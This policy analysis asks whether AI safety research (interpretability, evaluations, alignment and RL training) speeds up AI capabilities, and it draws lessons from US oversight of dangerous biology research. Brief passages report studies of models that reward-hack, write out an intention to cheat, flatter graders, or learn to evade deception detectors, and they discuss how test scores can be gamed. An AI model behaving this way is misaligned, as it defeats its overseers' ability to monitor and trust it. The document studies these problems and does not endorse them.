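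Another commenter asked for "one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance" that research into models' internals had decisively influenced. This commenter saw "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" so far, and argued that an effect being conceivable doesn't show that it happens. The commenter also thought researchers could separate safety gains from capability gains by measuring both. Someone replied that Hyena was probably an example, if it delivered what its designers promised. They added that interpretability can be useful only if it helps people build more reliable systems, and that a more reliable system is more capable.

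The challenger had the stronger case in 2023, since Hyena was a promising design but not yet an advance in leading models. But the challenge set a high standard, requiring a substantial example that improved on the best existing systems and owed its success to interpretability. A regulator has reason to care about methods that fall well short of that standard, because by the time a method meets it, every developer may be using that method.

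### Interpretability inside the training process

Since 2025, several teams have used interpretability tools in training itself. They went further than H3's designers, who took an idea from interpretability and then did ordinary engineering.

In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025), Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used a public sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that the university group trains in project 1. Only a few of the autoencoder's features are active at once, and ideally each corresponds to a concept. The team ran text through GPT-2, used the autoencoder to list the concepts active at each token, and kept those that most influenced the prediction of the next token. They then trained a new model to predict both the next token and these concepts, and to feed its predicted concepts back into its own processing.

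The largest model had 1.38 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the version of GPT-2 that supplied the concepts. In a 200-billion-token run, it matched the performance of ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. In shorter runs of 20 billion tokens, average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests rose from 48.7% to 49.7%, while a standard form of distillation reached 49.1%.

The method reduces the data needed for training but may not reduce the computation. Tack and colleagues insert a concept after every token, which doubles the sequence length in all later layers, and they acknowledge that this takes more FLOPs than ordinary training. With 21.5% fewer tokens, total computation falls only if computation per token rises by less than about 27% (1 ÷ 0.785 ≈ 1.27). To stay below that limit, they would have to insert the concepts in roughly the last quarter of the network. The method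 would therefore be most attractive to a developer who was running out of good text.

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, improved an existing model instead. The researchers, from Northeastern University and Apple, worked with school-level word problems in mathematics:

1. They had the model solve each problem twice, so that one solution was right and the other wrong.
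2. They fed the wrong solution back to the model one token at a time and let it finish from there, until they found the token after which it could no longer reach the right answer.
3. They searched for the small set of components that favoured the right token at that point.
4. They trained only those components, for 50 steps.

Accuracy rose by up to 11.4%, in some cases after changes to as little as 1.59% of the model's components. Scores on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness hardly changed. The method finds the step that fails and repairs it, which is quite close to the debugging tool that the commenter in 2023 had in mind. However, the test problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of mathematics. One of the models had 9 billion parameters, and frontier models solve problems of this kind easily.

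The third example is closer to safety work. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a way to train a model to correct its own false statements. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether something is present, such as a false claim. During training, the model tries to retract or correct its errors, and a probe scores each attempt. Other checks keep the result readable and on topic. False statements fell by 58% when the system generated 32 candidates and kept the best.

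Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model itself making fewer false statements. Another 35 came from placing the corrections in the text as the model wrote it, and the last 13 came from the corrections fixing errors. Most of the benefit therefore depends on extra components that run alongside the model. The company in project 5 could use this method for its honesty training.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists three similar methods from other teams. One improved results after alignment training while using less computation, another used features to choose more varied training data, and a third suppressed unwanted features so that models performed better on real tasks.

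The newer work meets the 2023 challenge only in part. Tack's and Prakash's teams used models far smaller than those at the frontier, and Chan's point about ideas that fade as models grow applies to their methods too. Sharkey and colleagues also found in 2025 that methods based on interpretability did not generally beat methods that ignore a model's internals. But the newer work does meet the part of the challenge about decisive influence. Tack and colleagues needed the sparse autoencoder to get the concepts they trained on, and Prakash and colleagues had to locate the components to know which ones to change. It is no longer fair to describe the field's side effects as "pretty much zero", although those published so far are still small.

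Companies have little reason to publish the larger capability gains they get from interpretability research. Sharkey and colleagues note that companies strongly influence the field and publish selectively. A developer that had cut its training costs with an interpretability tool would probably not disclose it, so the public record is likely to understate the effect. Inspectors with access to training code could learn more than anyone could from surveying papers.

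### What a drafter can presume

The evidence supports a presumption of no capability side effects for projects in which researchers examine an existing model and report what they find, but not for interpretability as a whole. In all three newer examples, someone had to take the further step of training a model with the tool, and the law can restrict that step directly. Tack and colleagues used a public autoencoder in the same way that the company in project 2 uses the university group's features. A drafter can exempt the group without exempting the company if the exemption covers studying a model but not every use of the results.

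A list of approved techniques would work less well, because one company could use a probe to watch a model for lies while another used the same probe to train a model. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan put probes among the less risky methods because probes usually had no major implications for how developers build models. By 2026, researchers were using probes to decide what a model should learn.

Using a detection tool in training may also make the tool less reliable. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that if developers trained models against methods for detecting deception, the models would learn to avoid the known signs and deceive in other ways. The probes in *Features as Rewards* use the features of the original model rather than the model being trained, which should make them harder to fool. A presumption for studying models would not cover honesty training, but a licence exception could allow it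 on the condition that the probes are set up this way. Whether such training should get an exception depends on how much it improves the model in other respects.

Foundational discoveries are harder to deal with, because a project that only studies a model might reveal how to build a much better one. The law could require exempt researchers to report a result before publication if they find that it makes training much cheaper or models much stronger. This duty would resemble the MIRI draft's channel for inadvertent discoveries, but it should protect people who report from penalties. Few projects would have to report anything, so the burden would be light. But the duty would miss some important cases, because researchers can report only what they recognise. Anthropic's paper on induction heads explained existing models without improving any of them, so it would probably not have triggered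 the duty, even though H3 followed within the year.

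## Whether evaluations and alignment training make models more capable, and how to measure it

Evaluations and alignment training are more likely than interpretability research to make models more capable as a side effect. Developers can use a published evaluation almost unchanged, and alignment training changes the product directly. An interpretability finding makes models more capable only if an engineer works out how to use it. However, most rules for frontier AI would be unworkable without evaluations.

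### How a test can raise the ability it measures

An evaluation of an AI agent usually consists of a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and an automatic check of whether the agent succeeded. Reinforcement learning needs the same two things, so when the evaluator in project 3 publishes long software tasks with their checks, any developer can train models on them.

If a published test follows a pattern, a developer can write new training tasks on the same pattern and may not even need the originals, much as Prakash and colleagues took their training and test problems from the same templates. Reuse can also be accidental. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* warns that if evaluators publish their tests, solutions could end up in the training data of future models. Scores then rise even if the models have hardly improved, so the test stops being useful.

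Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies train on safety evaluations, because companies rarely disclose their training tasks. But the incentive to train on evaluations has probably grown, because more of them now test work that customers pay for, such as writing reports and working code. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes this shift from tests of exam-style knowledge to tests of useful work, such as OpenAI's GDPval.

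Elicitation can raise capabilities too. Evaluators let a model run code, keep notes, check its work and try again, and a company can build the same methods into its product. Evaluators could keep the methods secret and publish only the results, but then nobody else could judge whether a low score was due to the model's limits or to poor elicitation.

In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) expected that better measurement might also reveal commercial uses and so bring in more investment, or help researchers improve their designs faster. Cotra was about to fund such measurement at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and thought the benefits were larger. *What’s the deal with evals* is more critical, citing "steep capabilities externalities" because each new evaluation gives companies another score to raise.

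*Thoughts on these USD1M and USD500k AI safety grants* criticises a $547,452 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for testing how well language models do web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Graham Neubig, the professor leading the research, also co-founded a company that develops OpenDevin, an agent that writes software. His experience building agents made him well qualified to test them, but his company was also well placed to benefit from the test, even though Open Philanthropy had excluded projects to build more capable agents. An exemption that considered only the purpose of the grant would not have prevented that.

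### Why evaluators publish anyway

Rules based on a model's capabilities require someone to measure those capabilities. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies often write such commitments in an if-then form, promising certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. In *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better evaluations, arguing that both these commitments and other capability-based rules rely on accurate ones. All three bills before Congress would establish evaluations. A law that delayed evaluation work would therefore undermine its own enforcement.

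In an online exchange titled *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, the questioner thought a benchmark would be most valuable to someone building an AI to do AI research, since it would show where the AI needed to improve. Someone replied that anyone who wants to restrict AI research needs such measurements to do it.

The harm a published test does probably depends on the ability it measures. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model could enable a particular actor to accomplish. Few companies would compete to be best at helping with a biological weapon, but companies all want models that can do AI research or write long programs. The tasks in project 3 measure an ability companies already want.

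Cotra asked 47 senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI whether her call for proposals would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 11 said it would, 14 leaned that way, 4 had no idea and one leaned towards harm. Eleven respondents had felt torn at first. The survey shows broad support among people who worry about AI, but it measured their opinions in 2023, not the effects of any evaluation.

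Some of the written answers are more useful to a drafter than the totals. Nate Soares had no idea whether the call would help. He thought evaluations might create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to any danger they revealed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned positive but wanted to limit which work was funded. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million run that trained frontier models on a large variety of games, but probably good to fund smaller fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million. An exemption could likewise cover testing a model without covering all the training someone might do to prepare it for the test.

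*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) made the fullest case for openness. Paul Christiano ran the organisation that housed ARC Evals, an early evaluation group, and wanted the group to publish tasks, results and even small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. His "wild guess" was that the benefits would be 5 to 10 times the harm from accelerating AI development. He argued that people inside AI companies already knew what models could do, so publication would mostly inform outsiders, including policymakers.

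Part of Christiano's argument was about timing. He guessed that if publishing an agent design speeds up AI by one day now, it slows later progress by about half a day, because developers have already made some of the easy improvements. A day gained later is worth perhaps twice as much as a day now, since people will work harder on safety when AI is more powerful. On these estimates, the net effect is −1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0, so the acceleration does no harm overall. Christiano would accept any figure from 0 to 0.9 days for the later slowdown, which puts the net effect between −1 and +0.8.

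*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this kind of reasoning, along with the excuse that someone else would soon do the work anyway. It argues that speeding up AI should require much stronger evidence than people usually offer. A legal slowdown would also weaken Christiano's calculation, because the half-day is recovered only if developers would otherwise have made the same improvements later. If the law would have stopped them, publishing the design speeds up AI overall.

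Another of Christiano's reasons has held up poorly. In 2023 it seemed that agents built from steps a person could read might become very useful before they showed any serious reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers had by 2025 found frontier models writing out their intention to cheat after reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

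These objections weaken the case for publishing every task and agent design more than the case for publishing results. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that a company share its full tests privately with the government, other companies and outside evaluators, and perhaps publish a small, partly random selection. An exemption could treat this as sufficient openness, so that evaluators could keep the exemption without giving their tasks to every developer.

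### Whether learning from human feedback sped up commercial AI

The longest-running dispute about alignment training concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, developed the method in 2017 to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula.

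Reinforcement learning from human feedback turned out to be commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method. Critics concluded that safety researchers had helped to start the commercial race they feared. Defenders replied that companies would have found some way to make chatbots useful, and that safety researchers were too few to change the overall pace much. One defender estimated that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and completely ignored side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%.

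Nobody can rerun those years without the method, so the size of the effect remains a guess. An average is also a poor guide to the effect of a method that spreads to every developer. But there is good reason to expect any training based on people's preferences to make models more capable as a side effect, because people prefer competent answers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, list this argument among those they would not trust without data, but their own data, described below, support it.

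### Research on how reinforcement learning changes models

Safety researchers also study reinforcement learning, since the training that raises capabilities may also teach models to deceive or to please whoever grades them. For example, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. The paper is by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

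*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same problem with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form:

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.4. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so one round of selection raises the share of flattering answers by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. This can happen without anyone rewarding flattery itself. In the paper's small simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait correlated with quality still became more common, and one correlated with poor quality became rarer.

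*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to predict that more varied training makes an AI model more likely to learn to think about how it will be graded, because that habit helps on many tasks. The essay warns against taking the details of the mathematical model too seriously. The reward-seeking study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a real training run meant to raise capabilities, without safety training, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. Because these versions already existed, an exemption for the study would not have had to permit a new frontier training run.

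A developer could presumably use the same measurements to strengthen a useful trait, such as checking one's work, or to find out which training tasks waste computation. This is an inference from the subject of the research, not an observed effect, but other work on the same subject makes it plausible. Yuchen and colleagues, in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026), found that the main part of the change in a model's parameters follows a nearly straight line during training. They used this to estimate the end result from an early stage, which made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

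Banning research into reinforcement learning would therefore stop some of the most relevant safety work, but exempting all of it would also exempt work on faster training methods. The distinction suggested for interpretability works fairly well here. The law could exempt studying how training changes a model, but not using the findings to train stronger models.

### The Safetywashing study

The best attempt to measure how far safety and capabilities overlap is still the 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. They wanted to know whether popular safety tests measure anything that general capability tests don't:

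1. They collected scores on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, for 27 base models and 26 chat models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions.
2. They put the tests on a common scale and calculated the weighted total on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This total is a model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.
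3. For each safety test, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two lists rank five models in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A result of 0 means no relation, and −100% means the order is reversed. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

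The main results for chat models are below. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

| Safety area | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 79%, 62% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
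| Supervising stronger models | GPQA, QuALITY | 78%, 89% |
| Resisting older text attacks | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 82%, 66%, 46% |
| Knowing how likely one is to be right | Brier score | 96% |
| Knowing how likely one is to be right | RMS calibration error | 20% |
| Avoiding bias | BBQ Ambiguous, CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −37%, 29%, 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
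| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP (biology, chemistry, hacking) | −81% to −88% |

The two calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on a single test, not with the capability score. About half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues could estimate training computation for 21 of the chat models, and correlations with it were mostly similar. They also tested image models and again found that the type of attack mattered. Resistance to naturally confusing pictures had a correlation of 98% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered pictures had a correlation of −42%.

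The company in project 5 could choose to report almost any of these results for its honesty training. If it reported a gain on TruthfulQA, a regulator should suspect that the model had simply become more capable. A reduction in sycophancy would be better evidence, because more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

The two measures of calibration can give very different results for the same models. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both have a calibration error of zero because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and result, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A company could therefore improve its Brier score by making its model more accurate,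 without reducing its calibration error.

The weapons results would mislead a regulator in a different way. Project 4 tunes the model to be better at hacking, which would lower its safety score on a test like WMDP and raise its capability. Judged by those scores, the project would look like the opposite of safety research.

The study has limits that matter more for a legal test than for its original purpose. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 70%. Many of the models are closely related, which increases the uncertainty, and all date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older attack tests once measured something distinct from capability but later came to track it, so they recommend regular reassessment. They did not cover interpretability because it had no well-established tests.

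They conclude that the theory behind much alignment research is "counterproductive" as a guide, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. A test of which answers people prefer provides little evidence about whether a model would deceive its developer. If existing alignment tests mostly measure capability, researchers may need better tests for the problems they already study, rather than different problems to study.

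More importantly, the study compares test scores across many models and does not measure how any research project changes a given model. A company might improve its model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more capable, even though the two usually rise together. Another might reduce sycophancy with a method that also makes the model much better at coding. To find out how a project affects capabilities, someone has to measure the model's capabilities before and after it.

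### What a regulator could infer from a score

Suppose honesty training raises the model in project 5 from 60 to 70 points on an honesty test. Suppose also that, among the company's earlier models, each extra point of general capability came with about one extra point of honesty. The regulator can subtract the honesty gain that greater capability would normally bring:

remaining gain = 10 − (1 × capability gain)

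| Gain in general capability | Honesty gain expected from capability | Remaining honesty gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 10 |
| 2 points | 2 | 8 |
| 8 points | 8 | 2 |

If capability rises by 8 points, the company could have got most of the 10-point honesty gain by building a stronger model in the ordinary way. But this depends heavily on how much honesty is assumed to rise with capability. If it rises by half a point per point of capability, 6 points of the gain would be left after subtracting the effect of capability, and if it rises by 1.25 points, none would be left.

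A small remainder doesn't prove that the method caused the capability gain either, because any extra training might have improved the model. The company could give a second copy the same amount of ordinary training and compare the two. If the second copy gained 7 points of capability, the honesty method added only 1 of the first copy's 8 points.

A 2-point gain may be too small to distinguish from no gain. If a model gets about 70% of the questions right on a 1,000-question capability test, the margin of error for the difference between two separate scores is about 4 points. To reduce it to 1 point, the company would need about 16,000 questions, or fewer if it used the same questions before and after. A rule that allowed no capability gain would mostly punish people for chance results.

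Even a reliable finding of no gain applies only to the skills tested. A model could get no better at school mathematics while becoming much better at tasks that take days. A gain of 8 points also doesn't prove that the project was a pretext for capabilities work, because a very good method of honesty training might improve capabilities a lot as a side effect. Lawmakers have to decide how large a side effect to accept.

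### Why the measure can't decide approval in advance

Nobody can take the second measurement until the company has trained the model, and evaluations of existing models are a poor substitute. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that Apollo has made evaluations its second priority in research on scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

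A regulator could instead ask for a trial on a small model and make permission for a larger one depend on the result. That would suit honesty training, which a company can easily repeat at different sizes. But a side effect may appear only in large models, or it may fade as models grow, as Lawrence Chan argued about architectures inspired by interpretability. A small trial would reveal little about the frontier-scale study in project 6, and the company would already have the full model by the time anyone could measure it.

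Before-and-after scores also miss gains in other people's models. The university group and the independent evaluator don't train a new language model, so their measured side effect would be zero. But one company might use the group's features to speed up its training, and several companies might train their models on the evaluator's tasks. If someone turned van der Weij's framework into a faster training method, the gain would appear in whichever model used it first, perhaps years after the project had received its exemption.

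Companies can also manipulate the scores. If the regulator looks only at an average, a company can offset a large gain in coding with a loss in some skill its customers don't need. It can try less hard to elicit the model's abilities after the training than before, or temporarily train the model to do badly on the capability tests. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have tried to prevent misleading comparisons through informal norms, such as testing every method on the same model, but that later work often ignores them. They also find that people label capability work as safety research because a safety team did it, because it improves a company's image or because it attracts grants. An exemption would give companies a legal reason to use the label too.

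Regulators could make this harder by choosing the capability tests themselves, keeping some of them secret, requiring a separate result for each skill and having outsiders do the elicitation. With those precautions, measured side effects would be useful as a condition for renewing exemptions for work like honesty training, which mainly affects the model being trained. They would be much less useful for research whose main product is a publication.

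## Exempting by expected result: the rules for dangerous biology research

A regulator can't measure a project's capability side effects before the work is done, but it can ask experts in the field what they expect. An exemption based on expected results would cover every project except those likely to produce an outcome on a list. The researcher's purpose would not matter, so a company that cared only about profit could qualify while a sincere safety team did not.

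The United States has regulated dangerous biology research roughly this way since 2012. Biologists have a similar problem to AI safety researchers, because one way to find out whether a bird flu virus could start spreading between people is to make a version that does. Making the virus might help others prepare a vaccine, but the virus might also escape from the laboratory.

### From 2012 to 2024

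A 2012 US policy set up federal oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research whose results someone could misuse, with little or no change, to do serious harm. A 2014 policy gave duties to universities and other research institutions, and a 2017 framework dealt with research on potential pandemic pathogens. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged all three and covered more pathogens.

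The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, a White House executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then withdrew its notice on how to apply the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still considered it unclear whether the older policies applied in the meantime. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

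The 2024 policy therefore had little chance to operate, and nobody knows how well it would have worked. But it defines its terms more carefully than its successor does, which makes it the better model for drafters.

### The three conditions in the 2024 policy

The policy divided the research it covered into two categories. A project fell into Category 1 only if it met three conditions:

1. It involved an agent on a list. The list included the pathogens and toxins that federal law already controls as severe threats to health or agriculture, everything in the highest of the NIH's risk groups, and most of the next group down.
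2. Experts would reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, or the project actually produced one.
3. The research institution or the funding agency judged that the work was DURC.

Category 2 was for research that might create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and it needed higher-level approval. It also had three conditions, but the first described pathogens instead of listing them. It covered any pathogen that was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease, or that might become such a pathogen through the research. The second condition listed four outcomes. The third required reviewers to judge whether the resulting pathogen might significantly threaten public health, health systems or national security.

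The table shows the outcomes in both categories, with the numbers of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy in the last column.

| What the research does to the agent | Category 1 (2024) | Category 2 (2024) | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it cause worse disease or other harm | yes | yes, in humans | 1 |
| Makes a toxin stronger, or creates a new one | yes | no | not listed separately |
| Helps it escape existing immunity | yes | yes, in humans | 2 |
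| Makes it resist drugs or other treatment | yes | no | 3 |
| Makes it harder to detect | yes | no | 3 |
| Makes it spread more easily between hosts | yes | yes, in humans | 4 |
| Makes it hardier, or easier to disperse | yes | only if it spreads better as a result | 4 |
| Changes which hosts or tissues it infects | yes | only if it spreads better as a result | 5 |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | yes | no | 6 |
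| Brings back an extinct or eradicated agent | no | yes | 7 |

Each condition exempted different projects. A biologist whose microbe was not on the list, and could not become a pandemic pathogen, didn't have to notify anyone. Someone who only sequenced a listed virus was unlikely to produce any of the outcomes. The risk judgment exempted projects that produced an outcome without creating much danger. For example, the US government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) explains that making a very deadly pathogen even deadlier would not put a project in Category 2 if the pathogen still spread poorly.

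The risk judgment also depended on how well people could defend themselves. Under the guidance, the original Covid-19 virus had pandemic potential in early 2020, when almost nobody was immune and there was no vaccine, but no longer did by May 2024, because of vaccines, treatments and widespread immunity. A new modification that undermined those defences could bring the virus back into Category 2.

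### What experts can reasonably anticipate

Most difficult cases would have depended on the phrase "reasonably anticipated". An outcome met this standard if people with relevant expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident that it would happen, though an outcome they considered technically possible but highly unlikely did not count.

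The guidance on the definition required researchers to consider what a range of experts would think, because several people's assessments are more reliable than one person's. They did not need to convene a panel. Any hypothesis that an experiment tested counted as an expectation about its result, so a virologist who tested whether a mutation helps a virus to spread could not claim afterwards that nobody had foreseen that result.

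The likelihood could also be well below 50%. In one example from the guidance, an experiment on pandemic influenza will most likely weaken the virus, but experts think it might make the virus more transmissible. The project needs Category 2 review because an accidental release could do so much harm.

Neither document puts a number on "non-trivial". If a project has a 5% chance of producing a listed outcome, a reviewer who draws the line at 2% would send it for further review, while one who draws it at 10% would let it through. A 5% risk may seem acceptable for one project, but if twenty such projects went ahead independently, the chance that at least one produced the outcome would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A drafter who wants consistent decisions should give a rough figure and choose it with the number of projects in mind.

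Experts will sometimes be wrong, so the policy also required researchers to stop if a project unexpectedly produced a listed outcome and to tell both the institution and the funder. The assessment then started again.

### Work that the 2024 policy typically left out

The 2024 policy named several kinds of work that would not typically fall into Category 2:

- surveillance, such as taking samples from patients and sequencing the viruses in them
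- basic description of a virus, such as testing whether it binds to human cells
- testing and producing vaccines
- developing antiviral drugs against viruses that already circulate in people

The policy's stated reason for exempting such work was that it typically doesn't make a pathogen more dangerous, not that its purpose is good. The guidance therefore required vaccine strains to be weaker than the natural virus, and excluded drug development likely to create a resistant strain with enhanced pandemic potential. Any of this work could still fall into Category 1, and researchers had to watch for unexpected results.

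Researchers could therefore tell from the list what experts would normally conclude. An AI law could give similar notice for projects that only examine an existing model, since it is reasonable to presume that they won't increase AI capabilities as a side effect. The presumption would no longer apply if experts had a specific reason to expect a listed outcome.

### Ferrets and mice

The guidance shows how a test based on expected results can separate two experiments that use the same technique. In serial passaging, researchers repeatedly transfer a pathogen from one animal or dish of cells to the next, so that the variants best suited to that host take over.

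Category 2 could cover passaging a respiratory virus through ferrets to make it spread more easily between them. Ferrets have airways similar to ours, and researchers often use them as substitutes for people in studies of transmission. Category 2 would not cover passaging a virus through mice altered to carry large amounts of a human receptor (the molecule on a cell that a virus attaches to). Such mice can develop abnormal disease, such as inflammation of the brain, so a virus that becomes more harmful to them may not be more harmful to people. Adapting a virus to an animal often makes it less able to infect humans.

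A rule about techniques would treat the two experiments alike, and so would a rule about purpose if both teams wanted to understand a disease. The expected-result test distinguishes them because virologists know something about which animals are good models of human infection, but it works only as well as those experts can predict an experiment's results.

### What changed in July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dropped the lists of agents, a change it describes as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It applies to any biological agent, defined broadly enough to include a microbe that spoils food or damages equipment.

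The new central category is dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may not fund. Research falls into this category if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These can affect public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and a loss of trade in a farm product. Creating mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, counts under the first outcome.

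An agency may fund research that only "could potentially" produce an outcome with such consequences after an independent body has reviewed it. The review is meant to ensure that the project will not amount to dangerous gain-of-function research, so researchers may have to redesign their experiments to avoid the outcome.

The word "seeks" makes purpose relevant again, but purpose can only count against the researcher. A project that aims at a listed outcome can fall under the ban even if it is unlikely to succeed, and a good reason for seeking that outcome does not take the project out of the definition. "Achieves" covers actual results, and only "substantial risk" covers expected ones. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", and it now uses the old standard of non-trivial likelihood to define a different phrase, "has the potential". A substantial risk is presumably greater than a non-trivial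 one, but researchers can't tell by how much.

The policy's opening pages state that it does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs against a biological attack. But a footnote to the definition treats these countermeasures as a potential benefit to weigh against the potential harm. A vaccine project is therefore not automatically exempt, and two reviewers who agree about what it will produce may still disagree about whether the benefit is large enough. A drafter who wants to protect safety research should choose between exempting it and weighing its benefits, because researchers can't rely much on a text that seems to do both.

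The ban does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern" (mainly an institution or person linked to a country the government distrusts). The policy applies in full once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy "alludes to the risks of artificial intelligence" without banning its use in hazardous projects. The 2024 policy was slightly stricter in tone, since it encouraged but did not require institutions to assess computational work that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen.

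### Too vague and too broad

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who support tighter rules fear the vague wording will complicate the rules instead of clarifying them. One of them, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out to be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects the policy to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research.

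The American Society for Microbiology objects mainly to the breadth of the restrictions, arguing that stopping whole categories of research would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The experts in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) also warn that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

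The two complaints are connected. Under the 2024 policy, vague wording affected fewer people because most biologists could stop checking once they saw that their microbe was not on a list. Without the lists, everyone who works with a biological agent has to interpret "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences".

The executive order's broad definition covered research that could cause disease by making infectious agents or toxins more harmful or more transmissible. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would end or suspend such work. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, according to 虎嗅网, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. The 2024 policy had excluded the tuberculosis bacterium by name from its Category 1 list. Some of the other projects were on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.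 Some suspensions may have been justified, since a strain of tuberculosis that resisted all drugs would be a serious threat. But the overall pattern suggests that officials who rely on a general definition will stop a good deal of work that specialists had already decided to leave alone.

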